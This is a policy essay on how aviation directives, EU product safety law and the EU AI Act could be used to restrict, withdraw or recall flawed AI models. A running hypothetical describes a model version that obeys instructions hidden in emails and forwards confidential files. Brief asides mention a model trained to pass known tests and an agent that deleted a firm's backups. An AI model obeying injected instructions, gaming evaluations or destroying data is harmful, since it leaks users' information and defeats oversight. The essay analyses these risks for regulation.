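On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down at 35,000 feet. It lost about 100 feet and the autopilot stayed on, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes US accident records. JetBlue told the FAA that the fault was in an elevator aileron computer (ELAC), which helps control pitch and roll (AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*).

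On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls needed, and told airlines to act. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the FAA made the fix compulsory the same day.

EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025) required airlines to replace version L104 of the computer with version L103+ before the first flight after 23:59 UTC on 29 November. An airline could fly an affected aircraft up to three times without passengers to get it to a workshop. According to ch-aviation (2025), the fix for newer aircraft essentially reversed a recent software update and took a few hours at most, while some older aircraft needed new hardware.

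Airbus estimated that the problem might affect about 6,000 aircraft, and by 1 December it had fewer than 100 left to fix. That is a completion rate of over 98% in three days, compared with an average of 62% for American car recalls after five quarters. Airbus knew where to find the airlines, which had their own mechanics and an earlier software version to go back to. The airlines also couldn't legally carry passengers on an affected aircraft until they had restored that version.

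The two emergency orders asked for very different things:

| | 737 MAX, November 2018 | A320 family, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that prompted the order | 189 deaths | 22 minor injuries |
| Time from event to order | 9 days | 29 days |
| Required action | Change the flight manual | Replace or modify the computer |
| Deadline | 3 days | Before further flight |
| US aircraft covered | 45 | 2,007, of which about 550 might need the fix |
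| FAA's estimate of labour cost per aircraft | $85 | $255 |

Airbus could remove the suspect software because it had a replacement ready. Boeing had no replacement ready, but the FAA could have grounded the MAX until Boeing had one.

The regulators acted on the A320 before anyone had settled the cause. Clive Dyer, a radiation specialist at the University of Surrey, told Space.com that solar radiation on the day of the flight was normal and far too weak to affect the aircraft. He suspects a cosmic ray, Asianet Newsable reports. US investigators listed the software's design as a possible factor and kept the case open. The legal test requires only an unsafe condition that other aircraft are likely to share, not a full explanation.

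The order's requirements also depended on each aircraft's equipment. Only about a quarter of the US aircraft it covered had a combination of computer and other equipment that might need the fix, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026). Airlines were not allowed to install an affected combination on their other A320s.

Even with good records, EASA had to revise the wording of its emergency order. *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the order in July, identifies the affected computers by part number and allows airlines to install later versions that don't have the problem.

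### A directive for deployers

Suppose version 4.1 of an AI model sometimes obeys instructions hidden in incoming emails and forwards confidential files to strangers. The provider can correct the model on its own servers, but some deployers use it through a cloud company, and others run the weights on their own machines. The flaw is also much more dangerous for a deployer that lets the model send email than for one that uses it to draft menus.

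A directive could prohibit anyone from using version 4.1 with access to email until they had moved to version 4.2. A small accounting firm that wanted to keep the old version could propose an alternative, such as having an employee approve every outgoing message. The regulator should be careful about agreeing, because the firm would be assuming that a busy employee spots the bad messages, much as the FAA assumed that pilots would react within 10 seconds. The firm should first have to test whether its employees catch them.

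The second half of the FAA's legal test would be easy to meet for a single version of a model, because every copy has the same weights, whereas aircraft of the same type differ slightly in wear and equipment. The first half would be harder, because regulators have no agreed standard for when a model's behaviour is unsafe. They could at least follow the example of the A320 order and act before engineers had fully explained the fault.

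A regulator would also need to know whom to notify. Providers and cloud companies have lists of their own direct customers, but no public register records who runs which model. If an emergency order bound only those who received it, as in American aviation, many deployers would not have to comply at first.

Ansari discusses proposals for cloud companies to check their customers' identities and keep records for regulators. These would work better for training, where a few large customers run long jobs, than for everyday use, where there are huge numbers of small and often automated requests. A deployer might also lie about which model it runs. Registering every chatbot user would be expensive and intrusive, so a sensible register would probably cover only businesses that give models risky powers, such as control of payments or industrial equipment.

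The penalty would need adjusting too. A flight is a clear unit for counting violations, but an AI agent may start thousands of sessions in an hour. A separate fine for each session could bankrupt a company over a mistake that lasted an afternoon.

Aviation regulators can also rely on each other. The FAA based its A320 order on a finding by EASA, the authority responsible for the design, under an agreement between the two. No comparable arrangement covers American AI models deployed in Europe, so if one had a flaw, the EU would have to investigate it itself or persuade the American government to share what it knew.

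### Version names and silent updates

Directives like these would not work for AI models if "version 4.1" could mean one model on Monday and another on Friday. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) studied what nine providers and seven hosting companies disclose about changes to their models. They define a silent update as a change that materially affects users' experience but is not publicly disclosed. The change may be to the weights, a safety filter, the standing instructions the provider gives the model, or the rules for choosing which model answers a request.

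They scored each provider on up to 29 questions, using public documents and ordinary customer access. The average was 44% of the available points. Some of the results matter directly for a directive:

| What an outsider can find | Providers |
|---|---|
| Dated or numbered model names | 9 of 9 |
| Release notes or a list of changes | 8 of 9 |
| Documentation of a name that stays fixed to one version | 5 of 9 |
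| A central list of which version each general name currently points to | 2 of 9 |
| Release notes that flag changes relevant to safety | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names a fixed version customers can use | 1 of 9, in part |
| A way to check that the model in use is the one the provider evaluated | 0 of 9 |

Model names exist, but they often don't identify which version of a model a customer is getting. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. A deployer using that name would have moved in and out of a directive's reach without changing its own software. None of the seven providers with both a chatbot and a service for developers disclosed which dated version its chatbot was running.

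Safety reports can also leave unclear which version of a model was tested. OpenAI's 2025 report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but doesn't identify which of the dated versions available to developers, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", produced them. Anthropic came closest to a clear link because it evaluated the final released version of Claude Opus 4.7, but some of its results for dangerous abilities were the highest scores from several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

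Aircraft have also failed to match their documents. The 737 MAX's approved design included an alert to tell pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the alert didn't work on most of the fleet. The House committee found that Boeing employees knew this and that the company kept delivering aircraft with the fault. Regulators could call this a violation because they could compare the aircraft with an approved design, whereas nobody outside an AI company can make that comparison for its models.

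A directive would have to identify the host and its settings as well as the model, because hosts differ in which models they offer and how they run them. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, but Amazon's cloud service listed it for another 143 days. Microsoft applies filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own service doesn't have. Hosts may also store a model's weights at lower numerical precision to save money, which can change its answers, and only one of the seven hosts disclosed the precision for each model.

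Abraham and Bucknall measured disclosure, so their scores don't show how often models change. A provider that never altered its models could still score badly. One person did the scoring, though a co-author checked the evidence. Abraham and Bucknall also found that six of the nine providers have terms that restrict, or could plausibly restrict, benchmarking, which makes it harder for outsiders to detect changes by testing.

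Better records are technically possible. The model-hosting service Replicate labels each model version with a content hash, a code calculated from its files that changes if the files do. An evaluator who records the code can later check that the version is the same. Abraham and Bucknall also propose three triggers for action after an update. A large change in abilities or refusals would require a new safety evaluation, a measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documents, and a change to a component such as a filter would require a log entry. They offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations, and acknowledge that providers could learn to do well on the chosen tests while the model changed in other ways.

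The third trigger is probably the most useful for a directive because it would produce a record like an aircraft's maintenance record. It would also be the easiest to enforce, since a provider knows when it has changed a filter but may argue for months about whether the model's behaviour has drifted.

### Whether a fine-tuned model is the same type

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes version 4.1 on its own letters to match the house style. The new model has different weights and a different name, but it probably still follows instructions hidden in emails.

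Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses enough computing power, with an indicative threshold of a third of that used to train the original. This is a poor test of whether a flaw has survived, though it may be a reasonable way to decide who has to write the documentation. The hospital's fine-tuning would fall far below the threshold but might still weaken the model's safeguards. Abraham and Bucknall add that the threshold misses many changes that involve no training, such as new instructions or tools.

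The FAA's rule for modified aircraft would work better. A directive on version 4.1 would cover the hospital's model by default, and the hospital could ask for an exception if it showed that fine-tuning had removed the flaw. The hospital is in a good position to show this because it can test the modified model, which the provider may never have seen.

Fine-tuning can also introduce a flaw that the original model doesn't have. In aviation, a company that designs a major modification to an existing type needs its own approval, and section 21.3 requires that company to report defects. A business that fine-tunes a model and sells it to others could have the same duty. The right rule for someone who merges three models is less clear, since the result may have flaws from each. The safest default would be to apply the directives on all three until tests showed which were unnecessary.

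A directive adds least when the provider runs the model itself, because the provider can block the old version. It is more useful when a cloud company or a deployer runs the model and would otherwise have no duty to stop. A hospital or bank with its own copy is easy to find and has a lot to lose by breaking the law, but someone who downloaded the weights anonymously would never receive the directive.

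## How EU product safety law removes dangerous goods from a whole supply chain

Aviation regulators can look up who operates a faulty aircraft, but nobody keeps a register of baby slings. A sling may pass from a factory to an importer, a warehouse, an online marketplace and a parent, and none of them knows the whole route. European law therefore gives duties to every business along the way, including a website that only displayed the product.

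Two EU regulations contain most of the rules for removing dangerous goods from the supply chain. *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), better known as the General Product Safety Regulation (GPSR), sets out what businesses must do. The Market Surveillance Regulation, (EU) 2019/1020, gives national authorities the power to inspect, test and give orders.

The GPSR covers consumer products in general but not medicines, food or aircraft. Toys, electrical goods and some other products have their own EU safety laws, which set the manufacturer's duties. A kettle falls under one of these laws, but the GPSR's rules on marketplaces, alerts, recall notices and remedies still apply to it.

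The GPSR defines a dangerous product as any product that isn't safe. A product is safe if, in normal or reasonably foreseeable use, it poses no risks or only the minimum that using it involves. A product that meets the relevant European standards is presumed safe, but authorities can still act if they have evidence that it is dangerous. A product is not dangerous merely because a safer rival exists.

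### Who has to do what

| | Before sale | If the product is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Analyse the risks; keep technical documents for ten years; label the product with a batch or serial number and contact details | Correct, withdraw or recall it immediately; tell consumers and the authorities |
| Importer | Check the manufacturer's documents and labels; add its own contact details | Tell the manufacturer, consumers and the authorities; carry out the correction if nobody else has |
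| Distributor, such as a shop | Check the labels and instructions | Tell the manufacturer or importer, and the authorities; make sure that a correction happens |
| Online marketplace | Register with the EU's alert portal; give sellers a place to show safety information | Obey removal orders within two working days; tell buyers about recalls |

Under EU law, a manufacturer has to act as soon as it "considers or has reason to believe" that its product is dangerous. Under American car law, it usually doesn't have to act until it decides that a defect exists. The European wording would have given General Motors less room to keep studying its ignition switch before acting.

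If a manufacturer in another country ignores a complaint, the importer has to arrange the recall itself. A supermarket that sells slings under its own brand counts as the manufacturer, even if another company makes them.

For six years, each business must also be able to name its supplier and the businesses it supplied, so an authority can trace a bad batch one business at a time. The records stop at the last shop, because the rule doesn't require anyone to record which consumer bought the product.

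### From a test to an EU-wide alert

Suppose a marketplace sells a baby sling with a buckle that opens under load. An official in France buys one under a false name, which the Market Surveillance Regulation allows, and a laboratory finds the fault. The French authority assesses how likely the buckle is to fail and how badly a falling baby could be hurt, and concludes the risk is serious.

The authority normally gives the business at least ten working days to respond before ordering anything, but it can skip this in an emergency. It then orders a withdrawal of the slings still in the supply chain, a recall of those consumers have already bought, or both. The GPSR defines a recall as a measure "aimed at achieving the return" of a product, although repair is among the remedies the regulation provides for.

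France must enter the measure in Safety Gate, the EU's rapid alert system for dangerous non-food products, within four working days of taking it. The European Commission then has four working days to check the entry and pass it on to other countries. Their authorities must presume that the sling is dangerous, so the seller can't demand a fresh investigation in each country. If those authorities also take action, they have four working days to report it. If two countries disagree about the risk, either can ask the Commission for an opinion.

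The French authority can order the marketplace to remove the listing and any identical ones. To find those, the marketplace only has to search for the details in the order, using reliable automated tools. It doesn't have to judge whether a similar sling is dangerous. It must also contact everyone who bought the recalled sling through its site. If a seller's own website poses a serious risk that nothing else can eliminate, the authority can ask internet companies to block access to it.

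Product tests often find many faulty products at once. Retail Insight Network reports that France's consumer authority flagged 260 products from foreign marketplaces, and that sellers had withdrawn more than 100,000 units, including 57,000 toys. According to EU Reporter's *EU product safety rules*, 5 of 62 toy samples bought online passed EU-coordinated tests, compared with 10 of 27 from physical shops. The authorities judged that 23 of the products posed a serious risk. Inspectors tend to choose products they already suspect, so these failure rates are probably higher than those for toys in general.

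### What Safety Gate counts

Countries sent 4,671 alerts through Safety Gate in 2025, according to *Commission's 2025 Safety Gate Report shows increased action against dangerous products* (European Commission, 2026). This was 13% more than in 2024 and more than double the 2022 figure. Cosmetics made up 36% of the alerts, toys 16% and electrical appliances 11%. Dangerous chemicals were the reason for just over half of all alerts.

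Iraola Iribarren (2026), in *Record number of dangerous products intercepted by the EU in 2025*, took the record to mean that creams, toys and phone chargers had never been more dangerous, while the Commission took it as a sign that the system was becoming more effective. The count could support either view, because it doesn't include how many products were on sale or how many tests were done. Drug regulators have the same difficulty interpreting reports of side effects.

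Authorities also recorded 5,794 follow-up actions, such as withdrawals, border stops and recalls, 35% more than the year before. That is only about 1.2 actions per alert across 30 countries. Many of the products were probably never on sale in most of those countries, but some authorities may not have looked for them.

### The notice and the refund

A company must contact every affected buyer it can identify, using any customer data it already holds. If it runs a loyalty scheme that records purchases, it must let customers give separate contact details for safety messages only. If it can't reach everyone, it must publicise the recall through its website, social media, shops and other channels.

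The written notice is headed "Product safety recall". It shows a picture of the product, explains where to find the batch or serial number, and describes the hazard. It tells the owner to stop using the product immediately, lists the remedies, and gives a free phone number or an interactive online service. The company may not use words that play down the danger, such as "voluntary" or "precautionary", or mention that nobody has reported an accident. In the United States, most car recalls are called voluntary.

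The owner of a recalled product can normally choose between at least two of three remedies, which are repair, replacement and refund. A refund must be at least the price paid, without the deduction for depreciation that American carmakers can make. The company may offer a single remedy if the others would be impossible or disproportionately expensive. If a repair or replacement takes too long, the owner can always get a refund. The owner doesn't pay for postage, and the company must collect anything too large to carry.

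Even so, about a third of consumers keep using a dangerous product after seeing a recall notice. The European Union gives this figure in the preamble to the GPSR, and blames notices that are too complicated or play down the risk. This is presumably why the law controls the wording so closely. But a clear notice can't help an owner who never receives one:

share of owners who stop = share reached × share of those who act

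If a notice reaches 70% of owners and two-thirds of them act on it, about 47% of all owners stop using the product. Recalls of cheap goods are likely to do worse than car recalls, since people rarely register a baby sling and may give it to a friend when the baby outgrows it. Some owners will also decide that a €15 refund isn't worth the trouble.

European law does less than American car law to check whether a recall worked. Under the General Product Safety Regulation (GPSR), authorities may ask for progress reports and decide when a recall is complete, but they don't have to do either. The company also can't count a recalled sling that a parent throws away without claiming a refund, even though the danger is gone.

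### Sellers outside the EU

The GPSR applies to any online offer aimed at consumers in the EU, wherever the seller is. A product may not go on sale there unless a business established in the EU takes responsibility for it. This "responsible person" may be the manufacturer, an importer, a representative the manufacturer has appointed in writing or, if none of these exists, the company that stores and ships the goods. It must keep the safety documents available, cooperate with authorities and warn them about risks. Its name must appear on the product or packaging and in the online listing.

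This rule gives officials someone to contact, but many listings don't comply with it. *Online platforms often lack essential information*, from Latvia's consumer regulator, CRPC, reports that in an EU-wide check of 1,741 offers of childcare products, 32% lacked information about the responsible person and 48% lacked complete information about the manufacturer. The Brussels Times' *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026) reports that in the 2026 check of nearly 1,700 listings for childcare and gym products, only 58% had all the required details. However, the share of marketplaces that had registered with Safety Gate and named a contact for the authorities rose from 53% to 91% in a year.

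The responsible person may also be little more than an address. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *EU must step up its efforts* that having a representative in the EU doesn't work in practice, because it is hard to identify who is responsible and make them obey the rules.

Removal orders work quickly when they reach a large marketplace. Ireland's consumer regulator, the CCPC, issued 72 of the 252 removal orders in an EU action on baby carriers, slings and walkers. The marketplaces, including Amazon, Shein and eBay, removed all 72 listings, according to the CCPC's *EU and Irish consumer authorities order the removal of 252 baby product*. But some of the 252 listings were for products that had already been recalled.

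Dangerous goods fairly often stay on sale or come back. The Commission runs a program that searches the web for products already in Safety Gate. In 2025 it scanned more than 1.6 million websites and found over 20,800 such products for sale. That total doesn't separate goods that returned under new listings from those that sellers never took down. It also leaves out any product that a seller disguised well enough to evade the search, perhaps with a new brand name and photograph. A seller can make such changes in an afternoon, while an alert may take eight working days to reach other countries.

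Marketplaces must suspend sellers that frequently break the rules, but a suspended seller can open another account. The European Parliament (2026) has criticised the system as more reactive than preventive, since authorities step in only after people have bought dangerous products. Parliament wants every marketplace seller to have a verifiable return address and contact point in the EU.

In BEUC's *Joint letter to EVP Stéphane Séjourné on the European Product Act* (2026), 88 organisations ask the Commission to make marketplaces liable for what they sell. A draft law would do so, and would introduce a fee to pay for market surveillance and more central enforcement, according to Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026). Customs would also get new digital tools to spot illegal imports, according to Kroet's *EU Product Act would levy fee on imported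 parcels* (2026). The Commission can already punish large platforms under the EU's internet rules. In October 2026 it accepted Temu's plan for dealing with illegal products, after a €200 million fine, as EUbusiness' *EU accepts Temu plan on illegal products following €200m fine* (2026) reports.

### When an update changes the risk

The GPSR was written mainly for physical goods. It defines a product as "any item" that consumers are likely to use, whether paid for or free, including one supplied as part of a service. Software inside a device is clearly part of the product. An authority assessing the device's safety also considers separate software that controls it, such as a phone app for a heater, and any functions that learn or evolve. It is less clear whether an app with no device is an "item".

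A business that modifies someone else's product, "by physical or digital means", takes on the manufacturer's duties if the original risk assessment didn't foresee the change and the change creates a new hazard, alters an existing one or raises the risk. Changes made by consumers, or on their behalf, for their own use don't count. If the change affects the safety of the whole product, the business is responsible for all of it. The manufacturer's ordinary duties already cover its own updates, because a product must remain safe for as long as people actually use it.

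This test would suit fine-tuned AI models better than the Commission's computing-power threshold, because it would cover the hospital if its light fine-tuning weakened a safeguard. But someone would have to measure the risk before and after fine-tuning, whereas computing power is easy to calculate.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act treats software as a product more directly, covering apps and computer programs as well as devices. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send a warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and a fuller report within 72 hours (The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026)). They must send a final report within 14 days of having a fix or other protective measure. The 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines also apply to severe security incidents.

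### Liability for as long as the maker has control

A recall protects future users, while product liability compensates people who have already suffered harm. The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. Covington (2025), a law firm, explains that it covers AI and other software and allows claims for psychological harm. The directive applies both to software that people use over a network and to software installed on their own devices.

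The old rules, from 1985, let a manufacturer escape liability if the defect probably didn't exist when it first put the product on the market. That made sense for a ladder, which the manufacturer can't alter after selling it. But suppose a company sells a robot lawnmower in 2027, and a 2029 update stops it from detecting children. Under the new directive, the company can't use that defence if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a safety update, and this was within its control. It has control if it can supply updates itself or through somebody else.

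A provider of a hosted AI model always has this kind of control, so its responsibility continues for as long as it runs the model. A manufacturer of physical goods might try to avoid this responsibility by selling products it can't update. The Cyber Resilience Act should limit this, because from December 2027 it will require manufacturers to fix security flaws throughout a support period, which is normally at least five years.

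The directive also makes complicated cases easier for claimants to win. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective or caused the harm if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove. In most countries, companies can still defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. AI providers would probably use this defence often, since they regularly discover abilities in their models that they didn't expect. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that countries may depart from this defence, and that Finland will continue to exclude it.

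Many losses caused by AI agents fall outside the directive. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) says that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries to people but not for money the agent loses. Individuals will also be able to claim for lost data, provided they don't use it professionally. The accounting firm whose agent deleted its backups could not claim under the directive because it is a business.

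Governments have been slow to put the directive into national law, which they must do by 9 December 2026. When Reed Smith counted in August, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known public progress. Germany's new law takes effect on 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*), so at least four of the 27 countries have now finished. In countries that miss the deadline, injured people will generally have to rely on the old rules, because a directive binds governments rather than companies.

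The new rules apply only to products that go on the market after 8 December 2026. A model released in October could come under them later, because substantially modifying a product, even through an update, counts as putting a new one on the market.

Courts must also consider any recall when they decide whether a product was defective. This may make a company's lawyers reluctant to start one. But waiting is risky too, since each further injury could lead to another claim.

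### Duties for businesses that made nothing

American vehicle law puts most duties on the manufacturer, and an airworthiness directive mainly binds the operator. The GPSR adds duties for the businesses between the manufacturer and the buyer, which often have the information needed for a recall. A manufacturer in Shenzhen doesn't know which parents bought its baby sling, but the marketplace has their email addresses. The new liability rules also cover these businesses. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, an injured person can claim from the importer or the manufacturer's representative, or from the warehouse company if there is neither. If none of these businesses is in the EU, a shop that can't name its supplier within a month may have to pay.

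AI models also reach people through businesses that didn't make them, such as cloud companies that host models or software companies that put their own brand on them. A law based on the GPSR could give a cloud company two working days to stop offering a dangerous version and require it to warn every customer who had used that version. The company would also need a record of which businesses it had supplied. Hosts don't necessarily follow the provider's timetable for retiring a model. Amazon, for example, kept listing Claude 3 Haiku long after Anthropic had retired it. Keeping a model available for longer is convenient when it is merely old, but could be dangerous if the provider had withdrawn it because of a flaw.

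The software company would count as the manufacturer under the own-brand rule, although it couldn't repair the model's weights. An importer usually can't redesign a buckle either, but it can stop sales, warn buyers and give refunds. The software company could do the same, or switch its product to another model.

Large cloud companies should be easier to regulate than marketplace sellers, since there are few of them and they have contracts with both the provider and the customer. Platforms that let anyone upload weights are more like Temu or eBay, because somebody can repost a removed model under a new name.

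## The EU's power to restrict, withdraw or recall an AI model

The EU's AI Act takes much of its vocabulary from product safety law. Companies place AI "on the market", and authorities can investigate it and, in serious cases, have it withdrawn or recalled. But the Act treats AI systems and AI models separately. A model is the trained network, and a system is something a company builds around a model for people to use, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. The provisions on recalling a system are much like ordinary product law, while those on recalling a model are shorter and less clear.

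### Systems and models

| | High-risk AI systems | General-purpose AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Software that ranks job applicants | The model behind a chatbot |
| Who enforces the rules | Mostly national authorities | The European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Monitoring after release | A monitoring plan under Article 72 | Tracking serious incidents under Article 55, if the model poses systemic risk |
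| Recall power | Article 79: the authority must demand correction, withdrawal or recall | Article 93: the Commission may request a restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Start date | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2026 |

Suppose the ranking software starts to reject nearly everyone over 50. Article 72 requires its provider to collect and analyse performance data throughout the software's life, including data from the employers that use it, so the provider should notice. If it doesn't, a national authority can investigate under Article 79. If the authority finds that the software doesn't comply with the rules, it must tell the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it. The provider normally has at most 15 working days to do so. If the provider fails to act, the authority must restrict, withdraw or recall the software in its own country,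 then notify the Commission and the other EU countries. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and the other countries must act too.

Article 82 lets a national authority act against a system that complies with every rule if the system still puts people at risk. Ordinary product law allows the same.

The rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), nicknamed the Digital Omnibus, because technical standards and the national arrangements for checking the systems were late. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates.

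The postponement did not affect general-purpose models, which only the Commission supervises. Christoph (2026) points out in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that having one regulator should avoid the uneven enforcement seen in EU data protection law, where 27 national systems apply the same rules. But according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the Act requires national authorities to act against a faulty high-risk system, while the Commission can choose whether to act against a model.

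### From a question to a recall

With version 4.1, the model that follows instructions hidden in emails and forwards confidential files to strangers, the European Commission would probably start by asking the provider for documents. *Article 91* lets it demand the records that the Act requires the provider to keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. Each request must state its purpose, a deadline, and the fines for a wrong, incomplete or misleading answer.

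If the answers aren't enough, the AI Office can test the model itself. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 92*, it must first consult a board of national representatives. The office can evaluate any general-purpose model to check compliance, and a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. It can also appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

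The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules for these tests. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and for access to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It may ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logs of what the evaluators do, which is sensible because a provider that saw the test questions could train the model to pass the tests.

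An evaluator who could inspect both the weights and the machines that run them could also check that the model in use is the one the provider evaluated. None of the providers that Abraham and Bucknall studied lets outsiders do this.

Independent evaluators may be hard to find. Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with the model's provider or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. Christoph says very few independent people are qualified to test these models. Many of them have presumably worked for a developer recently.

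At several points the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue", a formal discussion in which the provider explains its tests and safeguards. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider can offer commitments. The provider of version 4.1, for example, might promise to block the model from sending email until an independent tester had confirmed a fix. The Commission can make such a promise binding and close the case. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle by promising to change their behaviour. Settling could be much faster than going to court, though a vague promise to "strengthen safeguards" would achieve little. The Commission can reopen a case if the provider breaks its promises, if the measures don't work or if the model's risks change significantly.

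Without an acceptable promise, the Commission can turn to the European Commission's text of *Article 93*. "Where necessary and appropriate", it may request a provider to do any of the following:

- comply with its basic duties
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern"
- restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it.

The Commission needs an evaluation before it can request measures against a systemic risk, but the line about recall contains no such requirement. Read literally, the wording oddly places the fewest conditions on the harshest measure. A court would probably still expect good evidence, because EU authorities have to act proportionately and a recall could disrupt thousands of businesses.

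The provider also has a right to respond. SpringLex's *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model* (2024) reproduces a rule that gives model providers the same procedural rights as makers of ordinary products, including at least ten working days to reply unless the matter is urgent.

### What a refusal costs

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, gives misleading answers, refuses access to a model or ignores a request under Article 93.

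maximum fine = 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, or €15 million, whichever is higher

Christoph gives a lower maximum fine of 1% or €7.5 million for failing to answer questions or refusing access. This seems to be a mistake, since Article 101 sets one maximum for all these failures. Cornelißen (2026) reads the article the same way in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. If the company earned €5 billion a year in the EU, that would equal about six weeks of its EU revenue. On financial grounds alone, it might prefer paying the fine to taking its main model off the market for three months. A developer with a turnover of €50 million would face a fine of up to €15 million, which is 30% of its turnover, and could hardly afford to refuse to comply.

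The Commission could presumably fine a company again if it still refused. But Article 101 doesn't provide for a penalty that grows every day, which would put more pressure on a company that kept a dangerous model running. The implementing regulation mentions "periodic penalty payments" in its rules on time limits, though it is hard to see what would give the Commission the power to impose them.

A fine also takes time. Before imposing one, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. It generally has five years from the conduct to impose the fine. Investigative steps such as a request for information restart that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time in court. These periods are reasonable for punishing a company but far too long when the aim is to stop version 4.1 from leaking files.

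### Urgent orders

The Commission can move faster under Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation, which took effect on 10 August 2026. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings for a fine. It needs only a "prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning that the provider appears at first sight to have broken the Act.

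Suppose hospitals report that attackers are using version 4.1 of a model to steal patient records, and a full evaluation might take months. Under Article 5(3), the Commission could order the provider to stop supplying the model in the EU while it investigated, much as the FAA can ground an aircraft before engineers have settled the cause of a fault. Article 93 mentions only a request, not an order.

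The Commission would still need signs that the provider had broken a rule, whereas the FAA can act on an unsafe condition whoever is to blame. If the provider had tested version 4.1 carefully and nobody had foreseen the flaw, the Commission might struggle to identify an infringement. It could argue that the provider had failed in its broad duty to reduce systemic risks, but a leak at a few hospitals might not count as a systemic risk.

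A provider could also argue that Parliament and the national governments never gave the Commission the power to order interim measures. The Commission set out that power in the implementing regulation, which it wrote under two provisions of the AI Act. Those provisions let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to a fine, but neither mentions interim measures. EU lawmakers normally put a power this strong in the main law, as they did in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

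The Commission could cite the 1980 Camera Care case as precedent. The EU's top court held that the Commission could order interim measures in competition cases, although the regulation then in force didn't mention them. The court reasoned that the Commission's final decision might otherwise come too late to matter. That argument seems at least as strong for an AI model that is helping attackers as for a dispute over the supply of cameras.

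The regulation allows interim measures "before opening proceedings", so a literal reader might conclude that the Commission loses the power once a formal case begins, just when it has more evidence. The regulation also doesn't limit how long an interim measure may last or explain how a provider can get it lifted. These omissions are common in AI law. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) surveyed 40 laws and other governance documents from the United States, Europe and Asia. Only seven contained binding requirements on stopping AI, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the AI may run again.

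### What it means to recall a model

Article 93 of the Act applies the terms "recall" and "withdraw" to "the model", but the Act defines them only for AI systems. In the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, recalling a system means trying to get it returned to the provider, taken out of service or disabled once deployers have it. Withdrawing a system means trying to keep it off the market while it is still in the supply chain.

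The power to restrict supply is clearer, because the Act's definition of "making available on the market" covers general-purpose models as well as systems. It includes free models and systems if they are supplied as part of a commercial activity. If a company offers free weights for download to promote its other services, the Commission can therefore ask it to close the download page to European users.

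Lawyers could read "recall" narrowly, so that a company must switch off the copies of a model it controls and stop distributing new ones, but need not retrieve copies from other people's computers. They could argue that EU lawmakers chose to define recall only for AI systems and did not extend the definition to models when they amended Article 3 in July 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. They could also argue that a company should be able to tell in advance what it has to do, because it can lose 3% of its turnover for ignoring a request. Under this reading, recalling an open-weight model would achieve little more than withdrawing it.

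On a broad reading, "recall" would mean the same for models as it does for systems. Article 93 lists recall separately from withdrawal, so recall should require something more. The definition for systems covers any measure "aiming to" achieve a return or a shutdown, so a provider could have to try even if it was likely to fail. It might have to warn every customer it could identify, offer a corrected version, use its contracts to make cloud companies stop running the old one, and ask download sites to remove copies. American carmakers likewise have to write to owners even though some will never bring their cars in for repair.

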